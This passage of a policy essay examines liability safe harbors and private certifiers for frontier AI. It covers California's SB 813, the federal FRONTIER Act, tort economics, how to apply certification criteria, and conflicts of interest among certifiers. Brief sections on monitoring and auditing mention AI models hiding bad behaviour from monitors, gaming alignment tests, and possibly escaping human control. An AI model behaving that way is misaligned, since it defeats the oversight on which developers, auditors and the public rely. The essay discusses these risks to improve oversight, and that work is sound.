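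Courts do make mistakes about technical matters, and Lawfare's essay adds that the experts who might help them often have close ties to the developers. But by Ball's own account, most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and reforms since the 1980s seem to have made the system more predictable. Legislatures could also write clearer rules for dividing damages between a developer and the companies that build on its model, which would help in a case like Manus. Good standards would make juries' task easier, and certifiers could publish them without giving anyone immunity.

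One of Ball's figures counts against his proposal. He reports that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. That program replaces lawsuits with payments to the injured, but Ball's seven elements include no such payments. If the safe harbor blocked the hospital's lawsuit, the hospital would get nothing from Larch.

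In the earlier version of his proposal, on Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that tort law can give a developer a reason to hide a danger. Suppose a developer discovers an unlikely but severe danger that no outside researcher has noticed and that would be expensive to fix. If the company keeps quiet, it can later argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The Lawfare essay, though otherwise more favorable to tort law than Ball is, raises a similar concern that companies may avoid investigating or documenting risks in case the records help a plaintiff.

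This seems to be a real defect in negligence law, but a safe harbor would only partly fix it. A developer could tell its certifier about the danger without worrying about an ordinary negligence case. But if it then decided against the expensive fix, the record might help a plaintiff prove recklessness, which would remove the developer's protection, so developers would still have some incentive to keep quiet. The Lawfare article suggests that a legislature could instead require companies to investigate and document risks, make good documentation count as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain risks so that ignorance would be no excuse.

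### The case against a shield

The Judiciary Committee's main objection is that certified developers would stop improving safety. A company that might be sued has a financial reason to keep looking for new dangers and to do more than the rules require. Once a certificate protects it, the company has little economic reason to do more than keep the certificate. The committee feared a "check-the-box" approach to a technology whose risks change quickly.

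A Lawfare article reaches a similar conclusion about "conditional liability shields", which protect companies that follow certain rules. It predicts that these shields would discourage companies from exceeding the rules and warns that safety practices could stop developing while the field is still young, though it does not reject shields outright. A certifier can counter this by raising its requirements, but it would have to notice each new danger itself, whereas a developer exposed to lawsuits has its own reason to look for dangers.

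The shield could also protect companies that use a certified model, such as the fleet owner in the committee's example who knows that the self-driving cars are unsafe. The committee thought the affirmative defense would discourage fleet owners from looking for problems, since an owner who knew of none could hardly be guilty of intentional misconduct. If someone died, the only penalty in the bill was that the certifier might lose its designation. McNerney removed the protection for fleet owners by limiting the presumption to developers. Ball's version would presumably not protect the fleet owner either, since it protects developers from liability for other people's misuse.

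The most direct objection to immunity is that it leaves injured people to bear losses that someone else caused. In the illustrative figures, a 2% yearly chance of $1 billion in harm means victims expect to lose $20 million a year. Without a certificate, they recover half of that in court and bear the other $10 million. Under the safe harbor they recover only 5%, so certification would have to cut the yearly chance of harm by nearly half, from 2% to about 1.05%, to keep their unrecovered losses at $10 million. The cut would have to be 23% under the presumption and 9% under the evidence rule. No licensed certifier has begun work yet, so nobody knows which of these reductions is realistic.

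The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already weigh a company's compliance with good standards. Courts can also disregard standards they consider too low. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found that the tug had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A safe harbor would prevent a court from making the same judgment about a certifier whose whole approach was outdated.

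The defense would help a careful developer if a jury misunderstood the evidence, even if the certifier's standards were good. The lawyers therefore overstated slightly in suggesting that it would matter only where those standards were bad. How much this benefit matters depends on how often juries get such cases wrong, and there have been too few lawsuits over frontier models to tell.

### Leicht's objection

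In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Leicht argues that a legal shield can attract developers only while the law remains a threat to them. Responsible developers would have little reason to seek protection if courts treated them fairly. He gives the example of a developer whose new model is largely safe but open to some misuse that nobody can prevent. The developer will accept a certifier's scrutiny only if it thinks liability is too risky even for a company that has taken reasonable care.

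The illustrative figures support him. Suppose a legislature improved tort law so that courts recognized careful developers more reliably, and Larch lost only 20% of cases instead of half. Larch's expected cost without a certificate would fall to $4 million. A safe harbor would then save it $3 million, which is less than the price of the certificate, so Larch would drop out. Courts could have the same effect without reform by deciding that developers are not responsible for customers' crimes.

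Supporters of certification would therefore have a reason to oppose improvements to tort law. Leicht finds this especially odd in Ball's case, since Ball thinks the present system is close to a lottery. The proposal would leave that system in place for every developer without a certificate and for makers of other new technologies that have no certifiers. Leicht is more hopeful than Ball that legislatures could simply fix the law.

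Ball could fairly answer that reform is slow and may never come, while a certificate could help within a year or two. Leicht concedes that reforming a large body of law can take a long time. But this answer justifies the shield only as a temporary measure. The other rewards for certification, such as sales and cheaper insurance, might last longer because they depend less on the faults of tort law.

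Leicht also worries about developers that expect their next model to transform the world. Such a company may think it will soon be so rich and powerful that a long lawsuit hardly matters. Then neither liability nor protection from liability would influence it much, and it could decline certification. Leicht thinks many of the worst outcomes are concentrated in cases like this. A voluntary certifier cannot stop a release, so he wants government to keep the expertise and authority to intervene. He fears that government would let both weaken if private certifiers seemed to be handling the problem.

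### Should compliance excuse carelessness?

The same question arises for drugs, cars, power plants and most other dangerous products. American courts usually treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, but obeying the rule does not by itself clear the defendant. Ball notes, however, that many states give companies a defense if their products comply with federal standards. The US Supreme Court has also held that approval by the Food and Drug Administration blocks certain lawsuits over medical devices, but it has declined to extend this to drugs.

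Economist Steven Shavell's standard paper *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) identifies four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favors liability. But the difficulty of tracing harm to a model, and the chance of a catastrophe that no company could pay for, both favor rules.

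The companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), considers using both at once. Each company chooses an amount *x* to spend on care. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, and an accident does harm *h*. Society is best off if the company minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

A company that worries only about lawsuits minimizes something smaller:

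*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue, and *y* is the company's assets. A company cannot pay more than it has, so it pays *min(h, y)*, the smaller of the harm and its assets. If victims sue half the time, a company treats a $1 billion harm like a $500 million one and spends too little on care.

The regulator's weakness in the model is that it cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that suits the average. The safest companies then take more care than they should, and the most dangerous take less. A company facing both the standard and lawsuits takes whichever level of care is higher. The more dangerous companies may go beyond the standard to avoid being sued, so Shavell finds that the combination is generally best. A full safe harbor would remove that extra care, unless victims sue so rarely, or companies have so little money, that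 no company was going beyond the standard anyway.

The model does not fit certifiers perfectly. A certifier examines developers individually, so it can require more of the dangerous ones. Companies in the model pay whenever victims sue, even if the companies were careful, so they always have a reason to reduce risk. Under negligence law, however, Larch gains from exceeding Quill's requirements only if a court might expect more than Quill did. The model also assumes that courts never make mistakes, although such mistakes are central to Ball's argument.

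Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, use those mistakes to make a better case for a safe harbor than Ball does. They imagine companies deciding whether to build nuclear plants. Some designs are safe and others need extra precautions. After an accident, a court may wrongly decide that a safe design needed them too. Fearing this, some companies with safe designs choose not to build. That is a loss to everyone if the plant would have benefited the public more than its owner, for example by reducing pollution. A regulator can prevent some of the loss by examining designs in advance and limiting the liability of companies whose designs it finds safe.

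Whether the protection should be complete depends on whether the regulator ever approves unsafe designs. If it never does, an approved company should owe nothing after an accident. If it sometimes does, full immunity makes sense only where even an unsafe plant without the extra precautions would do more good than harm. Otherwise, approved companies should still face negligence claims but pay lower damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think full protection might suit vaccines and other drugs but not airplanes.

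Frontier AI may meet part of this test, since useful AI models probably benefit many people besides their developers. But the economic model relies on the assumptions that government cannot subsidize companies and that fear of wrongful verdicts keeps some good projects from starting. The second assumption looks doubtful for the richest AI developers, which have kept building while exposed to lawsuits, though it may fit smaller ones better. A full safe harbor would also require confidence that certifiers seldom approve dangerous AI models, or that even a dangerous one is worth having. Nobody can yet be confident about the certifiers, and many people would deny that an AI model is worth having if it could help cause a catastrophe.

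Lower damages therefore deserve more attention than they have had in the American bills. In the illustrative example, a certificate that halved what Larch owed after losing a case would save it $5 million a year, more than the certificate's $4 million cost. Victims could still sue over ordinary carelessness, and the threat of a large payment would still give Larch some reason to do more than Quill required. Certification would have to cut the risk by a third to leave victims no worse off, compared with nearly half under the safe harbor. A legislature could start by reducing damages and consider fuller protection once certifiers had shown how often they miss a dangerous model.

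## What certifiers examine and how exact the criteria can be

Two certificates can count equally in court even if they are based on very different work. One certifier might spend a week reading Larch's records, while another spends three months trying to make Larch's model write attack code. A jury, an insurer or a customer can't tell how much to rely on either certificate without knowing what the certifier was trying to find out.

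### Three questions

Suppose Larch's safety framework requires the company to run a standard hacking test before releasing a model, and to add extra safeguards if the model scores above 60. The new model scores 55, so Larch releases it without them.

Quill could check whether Larch followed its own framework by confirming that it ran the test, recorded the score honestly and got the required approvals. Quill could also judge whether the framework is adequate, which depends on whether 60 is a sensible cutoff and whether the test is hard enough to reveal what a skilled criminal could get from the model. Or Quill could examine the model itself and decide whether it is safe enough.

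The answers can differ. Larch may have followed a bad rule perfectly, or it may have a good rule and still have a dangerous model, because even good tests miss some dangers. And a company with a carelessly written framework might release a model too weak to hurt anyone.

| Question | Main evidence | Access the certifier needs | Where the question arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Test records, release approvals, incident logs | Internal records and staff | Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit |
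| Is the framework adequate? | The reasons for each threshold, tests of safeguards and monitoring, past incidents | The same, plus unpublished test results and the people who set the thresholds | The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments |
| Is this model safe enough? | Attempts to get dangerous help from the model, measurements of its abilities, its behavior in use | The model, preferably including a version without safeguards, and data on how people use it | Minnesota's bill and Connecticut's pilot |

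The 2025 versions of SB 813 combined the second and third questions. An MRO would have certified that a developer had taken proper care and followed best practices with a particular model. The law California enacted leaves the choice open, because applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, is more specific about access. It lets the yearly auditor and the IVO see records, systems and staff. Larch could make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. It could impose security rules on the IVO too, but they would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The IVO must also describe in its report any material limit on what it could examine. This matters because a developer that cannot change an examiner's conclusions may still be able to withhold the worst evidence.

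### Undefined words in the 2025 bill

The first version of SB 813 did not define several of its most important phrases, including "acceptable mitigation of risk" (the test for an MRO's plan), "heightened care" (the test for developers), and "significant harm" (one of the grounds for removing an MRO).

In a letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce asked what these words meant and requested objective criteria to replace "viability and rigor," the bill's test of an applicant's evaluation methods. Both requests were reasonable. The law already requires ordinary care, so "heightened care" presumably meant more than that, but one MRO could have required slightly more and another far more. An MRO also could not have known whether one hospital losing its records for a week would count as significant harm and cause the MRO to lose its designation.

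The three advocacy groups that had objected to the liability shield criticized the vagueness for a different reason. They thought the bill gave the attorney general too little direction and MROs too much discretion, and they wanted clear, enforceable definitions before lawmakers delegated such decisions to private bodies. They also noted that some of the vague words protected MROs, because the attorney general could remove an MRO for a misleading plan only if the plan was "materially" misleading, and for departing from its plan only if it did so systematically.

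The bill also set only loose limits on what an MRO could certify. An applicant could design its plan for one part of the AI market, but the committee pointed out that the bill did not then confine the MRO to that part. An MRO specializing in medical AI, for example, could have certified self-driving software.

A vague standard is more dangerous when a private certifier applies it than when a court does. Courts often apply vague standards, such as "ordinary care", but judges explain their decisions in public, the losing side can appeal, and later courts build on the result. An MRO would have worked out the meaning of "heightened care" in decisions about individual clients, most of which outsiders would never have seen in full.

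The bill's supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that it is extremely hard to predict what AI will be able to do, or when. If the bill had named a particular hacking test in 2025, the test might have become too easy for new models before the first MRO opened.

This is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute, but it does not justify vague goals, because a legislature can decide how many deaths or how much damage counts as significant without forecasting the technology.

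### Applying the federal test to one model

The FRONTIER Act does define its central standard. A developer's precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This sounds like a calculation, so we can try one.

Suppose Larch is now a very large developer with a general-purpose model that is good at programming and biology. Quill starts with these invented figures for one year:

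- The model's benefits to its users are worth $4 billion.
- There is a 2% chance that the model contributes to a cyberattack that kills 200 people and causes $8 billion in damage.
- There is an unknown chance that it helps someone create a disease that kills 1 million people.

To compare benefits with deaths, Quill counts each death as a $10 million loss. The cyberattack would then be a $10 billion harm, and a 2% chance of it is an expected loss of $200 million. That leaves $3.8 billion of benefit. The disease would be a $10 trillion harm, so the model passes if the chance of it is 1 in 10,000 (an expected loss of $1 billion) and fails if the chance is 1 in 1,000 (an expected loss of $10 billion). The break-even point is about 1 in 2,600.

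Quill might estimate this chance by multiplying four numbers: how many people try to use the model for such an attack each year, how often its safeguards fail, how often its help is decisive, and how often the resulting attack reaches that scale. With two attempts a year, a 5% failure rate, a 1% chance that the help is decisive and a 10% chance of reaching that scale, the result is 1 in 10,000. With 20 attempts, it is 1 in 1,000.

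The same model would therefore pass or fail depending on how many people want to start a pandemic, which Quill cannot learn by examining Larch. Quill could get some idea of how often the safeguards fail by attacking them, and some idea of how much the model's help matters from trials that compare novices working with and without it. Quill has no good way to measure the other two numbers, although the government might know more than Quill about how many people want to start a pandemic.

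The benefits are also uncertain, and most of the information about them would come from Larch. Suppose a rival's model could already give users $3.5 billion of the $4 billion. If Quill counts only the remaining $500 million, Larch's model fails even at 1 in 10,000. The bill does not specify whether to count total or additional benefits. It is clearer about risk, where it excludes dangerous information that people can find publicly in much the same form. Finding the information in another general-purpose AI model is not enough, so Larch could not excuse its model by showing that a rival's gives the same dangerous help.

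Larch might also argue that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a treatment that saves a million lives. At $10 million a life, that adds $10 billion to the benefits, and the model would pass even at the higher risk. Quill would have little evidence for accepting or rejecting the claim.

#### Cheap precautions

Even with better numbers, the test could fail to require a worthwhile safeguard. Suppose the chance of the disease is 1 in 10,000, and a filter that costs $10 million a year would halve it, preventing $500 million in expected losses. Larch's model already passes without the filter, so on a literal reading the bill's standard does not require it.

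In negligence cases, courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, as in the case of the tugboat without a radio. The federal test compares a model's total benefits with its total catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while remaining needlessly dangerous. Congress could fix this by also requiring any precaution that costs little compared with the risk it removes.

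The Under Secretary could fill some of the other gaps, because the bill tells that official to set minimum requirements for assessments. These might include a common baseline for benefits and a margin for error, though the word "ensure" in the definition may already imply some margin. Hadfield and Clark's proposed target for biological weapons is easier to test because it ignores benefits, but it gives the certifier no way to weigh a small increase in danger against a large medical benefit.

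### What a legislature could specify

A statute could settle several things without telling certifiers which tests to run:

- **The harms that count, and how severe they must be.** The FRONTIER Act does this in its definition of catastrophic risk.
- **The comparison.** The law could state whether a certifier should compare a world with the model to one without it, or only to one with existing rival models.
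- **Access.** A certifier could have a right to specified kinds of evidence and a duty to report any refusal.
- **Inconclusive evidence.** The law could state whether a model passes or fails when the certifier cannot tell.
- **Changes that reopen a certificate.** These could include a serious incident or a public release of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

The rule on inconclusive evidence may matter most. In the example, an honest Quill might report that the chance of the disease is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Larch then fails if the law allows a certificate only when the certifier is confident that the standard is met, but passes if the law requires a certificate unless the certifier has shown a danger. Elected lawmakers should choose between these rules, because the choice determines who bears the risk when the evidence is inconclusive.

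Certifiers could then choose and revise benchmarks and methods of attack. The FRONTIER Act would require every applicant to explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in frontier models. It also provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on licensing for particular catastrophic risks. Under the final text on GovBuddy, California's agency must regularly review its criteria in light of new technology and practices.

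This division would answer most of the advocacy groups' complaint about delegation, since private certifiers would no longer decide how much danger the public must accept. It would only partly satisfy the Chamber of Commerce, because companies would know what counted as significant harm but still have no permanent checklist for passing.

### How much the examiner takes on trust

Even with clear criteria, a certifier may have to rely on what the developer tells it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much the certifier is relying on the developer's statements. The paper's many contributors include Ball, Fathom's Bri Treece, and staff of the testing groups METR and Apollo Research, though they may not agree with every claim in it.

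Their auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, so the work would cover all three questions above. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

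Suppose Larch tells Quill that the models its own engineers use have the same safeguards as its public model. At a low level, Quill might record the statement and test only the public model. At a higher level, Quill would inspect the internal systems and their logs.

Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon, which involves seeing more private information, relying less on the company's statements and examining the company more broadly. They consider the third and fourth levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

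The recommended access increases with the level. It can include the model's internal workings, its training process, governance records, interviews with staff, and how the company divides its computing power among projects. From records of computing power, for example, an auditor might discover a large undisclosed training run. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material only to certain auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize material that the company will not hand over, but the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

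Lawmakers could use a scale like this without choosing any tests. They could require a minimum level for every certificate, or reserve the strongest legal protection for the higher levels. Connecticut's pilot doesn't distinguish between levels, so a developer can offer its verification as evidence however much the IVO had to take on trust. The pilot's exception for developers that misled their IVO will matter as long as auditors cannot rule out deception themselves.

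### What current methods can support

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic are probably the closest thing yet to a certifier's work. They examined parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), in which the company argued that the catastrophic risks from its models were low. One part covered misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic broke its argument into eight main claims and expressed many of them in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated." A certifier applying the federal test would have to turn such phrases into probabilities.

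In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to confidently ruling out misalignment.

How long a certificate could last depends partly on why the risk is low. If a model is safe only because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that assurance may disappear with the next model, while more of it might carry over if the safety comes from strong safeguards.

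The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publishing. But a state-authorized certifier would need a legal right to report its findings even if the client objected.

METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, on the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

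That finding complicates the easiest of the three questions, whether a company has followed its own framework. Compliance is easy to check only when the company's rules are exact. If a framework requires new precautions once a model crosses a threshold, and experts with internal data cannot tell whether the model has crossed it, they also cannot tell whether the company has complied.

More access did not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. A public authorizing body could reduce this problem if it had the right to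 see the unredacted version, as the Under Secretary would under the FRONTIER Act.

When outside reviewers cannot measure a risk, they can still judge whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. METR did this with an earlier report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. A certifier could refuse a certificate on the same ground without proving that the model was dangerous.

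#### Monitoring

Many developers also rely on monitoring to catch bad behavior while a model is in use. The monitor is often another AI model that reads an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tracked the properties of frontier models that make such monitoring possible and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their effectiveness and limits well.

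A safeguard can therefore get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose Quill plants 100 examples of bad behavior and Larch's monitor catches 95. Larch then releases a model that is better at hiding what it does, and the same monitor catches only 70. Quill's first result was accurate, but only for the old model. The AISI findings also support keeping methods out of the law, since a statute that prescribed one kind of monitor could leave developers relying on it as it stopped working.

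#### An honest certificate

Some researchers think the science is not yet developed enough to support the auditing under discussion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

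In its account of the Paris workshop, Fathom acknowledges similar gaps. Typical tests use a handful of prompts, while some failures emerge only in conversations of hundreds of turns. Evaluators also tend to test for the harms they already know how to measure. Fathom hopes a market for certifiers will produce better tests, and it may, but the first certificates will have to rely on existing tests.

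For now, a certifier could firmly judge compliance where a framework's rules are exact and give a reasoned expert opinion on adequacy. It could also report a narrow finding about a model's safety, such as that five skilled testers tried for four weeks to get working attack code from the model and failed. A jury in the hospital's case could learn a lot from that finding, but it would not show whether the chance of a pandemic was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. Current methods therefore provide little basis for a full safe harbor that covers catastrophes.

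### When the model changes

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behavior can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption fails.

Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic in-depth reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated tools would monitor what changes constantly, such as the model's responses to outside users and its software settings.

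The bills mostly rely on triggers. The FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that calls for a new risk assessment. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature, and letting customers fine-tune the model. After such a change, Larch would have to publish a new report on the model.

This definition poorly fits a case where Larch retrains a model, making it much better at hacking, but sells it in the same way as before. The Under Secretary might cover such retraining in the detailed criteria the bill requires. Quill could also have to report it under its duty to file supplemental reports. The definition in Connecticut's pilot covers changes to the training data, so an IVO there would more clearly have to reassess the retrained model.

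Automatic withdrawal creates a legal problem when protection depends on having a certificate on the day of the injury. Suppose Quill certified Larch on the assumption that Larch's filter blocks at least 95% of requests for attack code. An update on June 3 lowers the figure to 80%, criminals attack the hospital on June 10, and Quill discovers the change on June 20. If the certificate lapsed on June 3, Larch lost its protection before anyone knew there was a problem. If it lapsed on June 20, Larch is protected for the June 10 attack even though its filter had already fallen below 95%.

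The earlier date seems fairer if Larch controls the update and could have tested the filter first. The later date is easier to defend if the figure fell because outsiders invented a new attack. A statute or the certifier's plan should specify in advance which date applies. The choice matters less under a rebuttable presumption, because the hospital could use the failed filter as evidence against Larch even if the certificate was still in force.

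A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop in case nobody notices a change that makes a finding out of date. Findings about a model should probably expire sooner than findings about how a company is run.

#### Company or model

This difference in pace also matters in deciding whether to certify the company or the model. McNerney's amended bill covered models and applications, while Ball proposed certifying companies. Brundage and colleagues favor looking at the whole company, because risk also depends on its computing hardware and governance, and a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. TechNet raised a related concern that an overly academic approach might overlook internal risk testing and safeguards.

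Examining companies is already possible to some extent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents they used internally. An assessment limited to models on sale would have left out agents used only internally.

A court will still want evidence about the model that did the damage, so a two-part certificate is probably best. The first part would cover the company's framework, security and internal use of AI, and the certifier might renew it every year or two. The second would cover a particular model and its safeguards, list the dangers the certifier tested for, and lapse after a major change. If the hospital sued, Larch could use the first part to show that it was generally careful, but it would need a current second part to claim any protection for the model the criminals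 used.

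## Who chooses and pays the certifier

A certifier with good tests must also be willing to report bad results. Under most of the American proposals, the company Quill judges would also hire it, pay its fees and decide whether to rehire it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an "inherent conflict of interest" in its 2025 analysis of SB 813. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the same objection in an AI Frontiers essay and would prefer that insurers judge the companies.

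### How a certifier comes to depend on its client

Suppose Quill has five clients, including Larch, that each pay it $4 million a year. If Quill refuses Larch a certificate and Larch leaves, Quill will lose a fifth of its income and probably have to lay people off. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so Quill may not be able to replace Larch. Quill's managers know this, so they are under pressure to certify Larch even if Larch never threatens to leave.

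The problem gets worse if Quill also sells Larch advice. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars as a consultant to the energy company Enron while auditing its books. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. If Quill had helped Larch design a filter, it would also be reluctant to report that the filter doesn't work.

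A certifier's staff can have conflicts of interest even if the firm's finances are sound. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, and some still own its shares. Koivula and Tlaie note that they usually cannot sell these shares until some time has passed. Others may hope to work for a developer, which gives them a reason not to embarrass it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that developers often lure qualified people away with lucrative offers.

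Industry experience is also useful, since a former Larch engineer may know which internal systems get the least attention. And a tester might impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw. So a certifier probably shouldn't exclude everyone with industry experience, even if it could.

A certifier that relies on a developer's goodwill for access may also soften its criticism to keep that access. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of one of METR's reviews, though it did not. Technical arrangements can reduce this dependence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see an outside evaluator's test prompts.

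Nonprofit certifiers may depend on donors instead of fees. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote auditing, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Kahn lists Fathom and a specialized AI insurer among its funders, and AVERI said that current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers had also donated. AVERI does not conduct audits, so these gifts don't influence any certificate. If a certifier had the same donors, however, some of those donors might own shares in the companies it examined.

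Fathom had a different conflict of interest. In 2025, while sponsoring SB 813, it told the Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified to become MROs, and named itself as one. Three advocacy groups doubted whether anyone else in the country could meet the bill's requirements. Fathom might therefore have earned fees under a law it had promoted, and would have had an interest in terms that attracted many developers. In its account of recent policy, Fathom now describes its model as one where the "builder, tester, and standard-setter are three separate entities". That separation would still allow the group that promoted the law to become a tester.

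### What the conflict rules restrict

The first version of SB 813 relied mainly on the certifier to check itself. An MRO would have audited its own board, resources and funding sources every year and sent the results to the attorney general. The attorney general would have had to consider the MRO's independence from the AI industry, but the bill set no threshold. A self-audit might help an honest certifier notice a problem, but a compromised one could write a reassuring report.

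The conflict-of-interest rules that McNerney's amendments required would have gone further, covering reports on directors and donors and disclosure of income from certification. The amended bill would have revealed a certifier's dependence on a client or donor, but did not itself limit that dependence.

California's enacted law is stricter about fees. The final text on GovBuddy also makes independence from clients a criterion. It lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. Larch could not offer Quill more for a good report than for a bad one, though it could still replace Quill the year after a bad report.

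The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets different conflict-of-interest rules for yearly compliance auditors and IVOs. A developer may not hire an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other, and may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The bill contains no such bans for IVOs, even though their work requires more judgment. It leaves their conflict rules to the Under Secretary, who must require IVOs to report their funding and revenue and to audit their own staff and leadership. The official who signs an IVO's report must also certify that the IVO has no conflicts of interest under the Under Secretary's rules.

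To get a license, an IVO would also need to show that it is independent of the AI industry. Read literally, this requirement might disqualify every applicant, because very large developers would be paying for the assessments. The Under Secretary will presumably have to decide what share of a certifier's income can come from one client. Most certifiers could not meet a 10% cap if there were only five clients.

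Ball pays more attention to staff. He suggests requiring people to sell their holdings in developers, keeping employees with recent frontier experience off a certifier's board, and capping the share of staff who come from the industry. Under a 40% cap, a certifier with 50 employees could have 20 from developers. That would let it hire experts, but those 20 could still do most of the important testing.

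| Proposal | What it restricts or exposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, amended in 2025 | Undisclosed donors, board ties and certification income | Repeat business and staff who want jobs with clients, unless the attorney general's rules covered them |
| SB 813 as signed | Fees tied to results, control by the client, undisclosed changes in funding | Repeat business, later jobs with clients, reliance on clients for access |
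| FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs | Undisclosed funding, refusal of access | Repeat business; also fees tied to results, shareholdings and later jobs, unless the Under Secretary's rules cover them |
| Ball's suggestions | Staff shareholdings, recent industry employees on boards, too many staff from industry | Repeat business, later jobs with clients, donors |

Ball's suggestions cover people who join a certifier from a developer, but not people who leave a certifier for one. A waiting period could help. For example, Quill's lead tester might have to wait a year after examining Larch before taking a job there. This would make it harder for Quill to hire testers, and it would probably have to pay them more. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would turn independent verification into a field of its own and attract engineers to it. If so, fewer testers would see a job at a developer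 as the natural next step in their careers.

None of these proposals changes who does the hiring. An experiment in India suggests that this is a serious omission.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

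Under the existing rules, audit teams needed a new certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification over inaccurate reports. Judging by the prices, many auditors were still not taking all the measurements. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The plants that kept the old system paid about 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300.

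The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
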